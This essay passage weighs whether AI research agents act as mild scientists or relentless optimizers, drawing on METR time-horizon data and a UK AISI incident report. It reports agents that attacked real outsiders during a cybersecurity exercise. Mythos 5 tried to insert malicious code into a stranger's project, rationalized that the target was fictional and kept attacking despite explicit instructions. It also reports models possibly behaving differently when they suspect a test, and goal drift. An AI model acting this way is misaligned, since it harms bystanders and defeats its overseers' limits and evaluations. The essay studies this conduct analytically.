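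Ngo and Yudkowsky also discussed a system that only answers hypothetical questions, such as which plan would achieve a result if somebody wanted it. Ngo thought such a system need not want the result itself. Yudkowsky replied that the plan is the dangerous part. If a search picks one plan out of a vast number because it reliably produces an outcome, the people who carry out the plan will produce that outcome, whatever the system wants. The manager who keeps the top-scoring proposal from a million chemists has the same problem.

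Commenters questioned whether abilities line up on one scale of depth, with world conquest at the far end. One took an argument that an AI able to cure cancer would be a dangerous agent and replaced curing cancer with other goals. The argument clearly fails for winning at chess, and the commenter guessed that it also fails for solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Even if it works for taking over the galaxy, anyone who uses it has to explain why curing cancer is more like taking over the galaxy than like winning at chess, because the argument has the same form for each goal.

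In January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI models were starting to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. A proof does not require money, allies or control of a laboratory, so this progress fits Ngo's view that some very hard science can be separated from ambition. But mathematics is the easiest case for that view. Curing cancer involves patients, regulators and scarce equipment, so a system working on it gets more practice at handling people. Yudkowsky was also most worried about systems able to defeat human opposition, so good behavior by weaker systems cannot refute him.

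In *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, Ngo (2022) argued that without substantial preventive action, human-level AI would probably pursue goals that people would find very undesirable. He thought realistic training methods could plausibly produce such goals.

### How long a task can agents finish?

Research consists largely of long tasks with many steps. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress on such tasks with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the horizon on largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new,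 harder tasks with checkable answers.

An agent with a 27-hour horizon cannot reliably complete 27-hour tasks. If failures occurred at a constant rate, its success rate would fall to 80 percent on tasks of about nine hours, and it would have practically no chance of completing the chemist's 2,000-hour catalyst project unaided. Real agents notice and fix some of their mistakes, so the constant rate is only a rough guide, but someone still has to check a long project along the way.

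The gains are smaller where the work needs judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Part of the reason is reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards success. Developers can easily apply it to code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes years to confirm.

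This unevenness is a problem for mildness. Deciding that a catalyst is good enough, or that a project is no longer worth continuing, takes judgment. Current training makes agents very good at raising a score that a program can check, but gives them less practice at recognizing when raising it further isn't useful.

Figures from inside AI companies are lower than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October 2026 the company's agents completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. The figure was 23 percent in March. Success also varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model for users).

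At roughly even odds of success, OpenAI's agents therefore handle tasks of about three hours, a ninth of METR's highest figure. The gap looks wider at 80 percent success, where Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that estimates based on METR's measure were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam attributes the difference to the messiness of real work. The comparisons involve different tasks and methods, so the exact ratios mean little, but the gap is a good reason not to treat a 27-hour horizon as three days of dependable research.

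Even so, agents are speeding up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the effect inside that company and, according to Newsroom America, estimated that the pace of AI progress may have doubled. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret much of it.

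The agents in these companies are helping to build stronger optimizers, which the third test of mildness forbids. Their employers tell them to do this, so it is little evidence of what they would do if left alone. But it does remove a safeguard. If the chemist asked her laboratory for enough computing power to train a large AI, the request would stand out, but such requests are routine at an AI company.

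### When the permitted route is blocked

Failure tests an agent's mildness better than success does, because an agent that can't finish its task must either give up or try something drastic. On July 28, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity exercises had targeted real people and organizations outside the exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this happened in 10 of 122 runs across several models. If runs were independent, a batch of 50 at that rate would have about a 99 percent chance of including at least one such run.

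In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. The institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the rate of such behavior is a poor guide to ordinary use. The agent only had to solve a single puzzle, a goal as limited as painting one car pink, and a mild agent would have reported that it was stuck.

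In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated versions of the incident and found that Mythos 5 often continued the attack even when, if asked directly, it correctly answered that this would harm a real person. It continued in every run they observed even after they added 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real outsider. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

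Mythos 5 often justified the attack by claiming that the target was part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the person was real, all of which favored the answer that let the attack continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish the task, but they did not have the training data to confirm it. In January, Amodei had imagined a larger mistake of the same sort, in which a model decides that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players.

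People reason this way too. A chemist who badly wants her catalyst to be safe can usually find a reason to distrust an alarming result, and a colleague has to talk her out of it. If she were sped up, that correction would come much later in her subjective time. Mythos 5 is therefore relevant to the human version of the thought experiment, even though its motives have a different origin.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. They recorded how often each model attempted the last step of an attack on an outsider, and what reason it mainly gave when it held back:

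| Model | Attempted the last step | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

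Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but only Opus 5.5 held back mainly because the attack was wrong or outside its task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier. The chemist's good record could likewise be due to either principles or obstacles.

The low rates for newer Anthropic models are encouraging but hard to interpret. Those models were much more likely to suspect an alignment test than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also uncertain, because the model stated in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it may behave differently when it believes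 the consequences are real.

The incident supports part of Yudkowsky's argument. Once the expected route was closed, the agent treated deceiving people as another way to solve the problem, without having been trained for rivalry. It is weaker evidence for a general drive for control. Järviniemi and colleagues think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task, and none of their findings shows Mythos 5 seeking influence for later use. In both companies' models, attack rates at first rose with capability. Mythos 5 attacked far more often than the less capable Opus 4.8, and GPT-6 Astra far more often than GPT-5.5. Anthropic's later models broke this pattern, with lower attack rates. If training caused the drop, Ngo was right that developers can separate skill from dangerous conduct, at least at this level of ability. The drop doesn't support him if the models were only behaving well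 for a test.

### Losing the goal or losing consistency

A relentless optimizer has to keep the same goal for a long time, and AI agents have not always done that. *Technical Report* (2025) measured "goal drift", an agent's tendency to depart from the goal in its instructions, over more than 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. All the agents drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period and faced pressure to change course. One worry is that an agent will adopt a means, such as making money, as a permanent goal, as if the chemist began collecting reactors for their own sake.

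More recent agents are steadier. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents that had to maximize profits for a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market mostly kept to that goal under pressure. But when they took over a record from weaker agents that had drifted, they often drifted too and didn't return to the goal. This suggests that starting a new agent gives limited protection against drift if it inherits a record of bad choices. The chemist's copies could make the same mistake when they read notes in which earlier copies have raised the standard for a good catalyst.

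Agents that can hold a goal over a long task are more useful, but they are not safer in every way. *Inherited Goal Drift* points out that agents' inability to do this currently limits the risk that they will deceive people. An agent that forgets its instructions halfway through a task would probably also lose track of a plan to get around them.

Agents can also fail without moving toward any other goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated consistent mistakes from inconsistent ones with a standard formula:

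error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". For example, a technician who always reports a 50 percent yield as 60 percent has an error-incoherence of 0, because all of the error is bias. A technician who reports 40 half the time and 60 the other half has an error-incoherence of 1, because all of the error is variance. Both have an average squared error of 100.

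Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from inconsistency. This is partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also appeared when they compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

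Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their inconsistency stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that minimizes a mathematical function step by step. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. On this evidence, failures of advanced AI would look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

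However, incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while both variance and bias fall. An old model might have an error of 100, split evenly between variance and squared bias, and a new one an error of 20, with 16 from variance and 4 from squared bias. The new model's failures would look more erratic because variance makes up 80% of its error, up from 50%. These results are compatible with Amodei's expectation that AI will become more coherent over long tasks as it improves, since agents could finish longer projects and still fail unpredictably when they do fail.

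A laboratory can remove much of the inconsistency by averaging its copies' answers. Averaging E independent answers divides the variance by E but leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging 16 reports would cut the second technician's squared error from 100 to 6.25, while the first technician's would stay at 100. Most of the error that remains after averaging therefore comes from flaws the copies share. Averaging also works only before anyone acts, because an agent that has deleted a file can't undo the deletion by averaging that run with others that left the file alone.

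Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with well-defined right answers, and they warn that bias could dominate in capable models if developers specify the goal badly. Mythos 5 may be an example. Its runs varied mostly early on, in whether they led to an attack at all. Once it was about to attack, it almost always did.

### Scientist, optimizer or unreliable worker

Agents behave most like a mild scientist on short tasks with a familiar method and a clear endpoint, such as checking a training run. This is partly an inference, because OpenAI measured how often agents succeeded, not whether they stopped once the result was good enough. But when the usual method works, an agent has little reason to look for a drastic one. Human chemists are probably mild much of the time for the same reason. A more direct test would give an agent an acceptable result early, leave it a large budget, and record how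 much of that budget it used on unnecessary improvements.

Some agents behave like relentless optimizers when the goal is easy to check and the permitted route fails. Mythos 5 is the clearest case, but models differ in how they behave, which shows that this behavior is not inevitable. Cybersecurity exercises may exaggerate the problem because the agent's task is to break into systems. The equivalent in a chemistry project would be a deadline, a measurable target and a safety rule that prevents the agent from meeting them.

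For now, "inconsistent worker" best describes AI systems across research as a whole. OpenAI's agents fail at slightly more than half of tasks that take a person an afternoon, METR's staff could not use the evaluations that models designed, and longer reasoning makes errors less predictable. AI agents can make some of the mistakes a tired person makes without the tiredness that would lead a person to stop and go home.

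The unreliability of AI research agents offers little protection against hard optimization, because a company can run an agent many times and keep the best result. If an agent succeeds 46 percent of the time and attempts are independent, five attempts produce at least one success about 95 percent of the time. The gain is smaller in practice because attempts by the same model usually succeed or fail together. With a reliable way to recognize success, a company can still optimize hard using inconsistent agents, but a flawed check will sometimes select an attempt that passes without succeeding.
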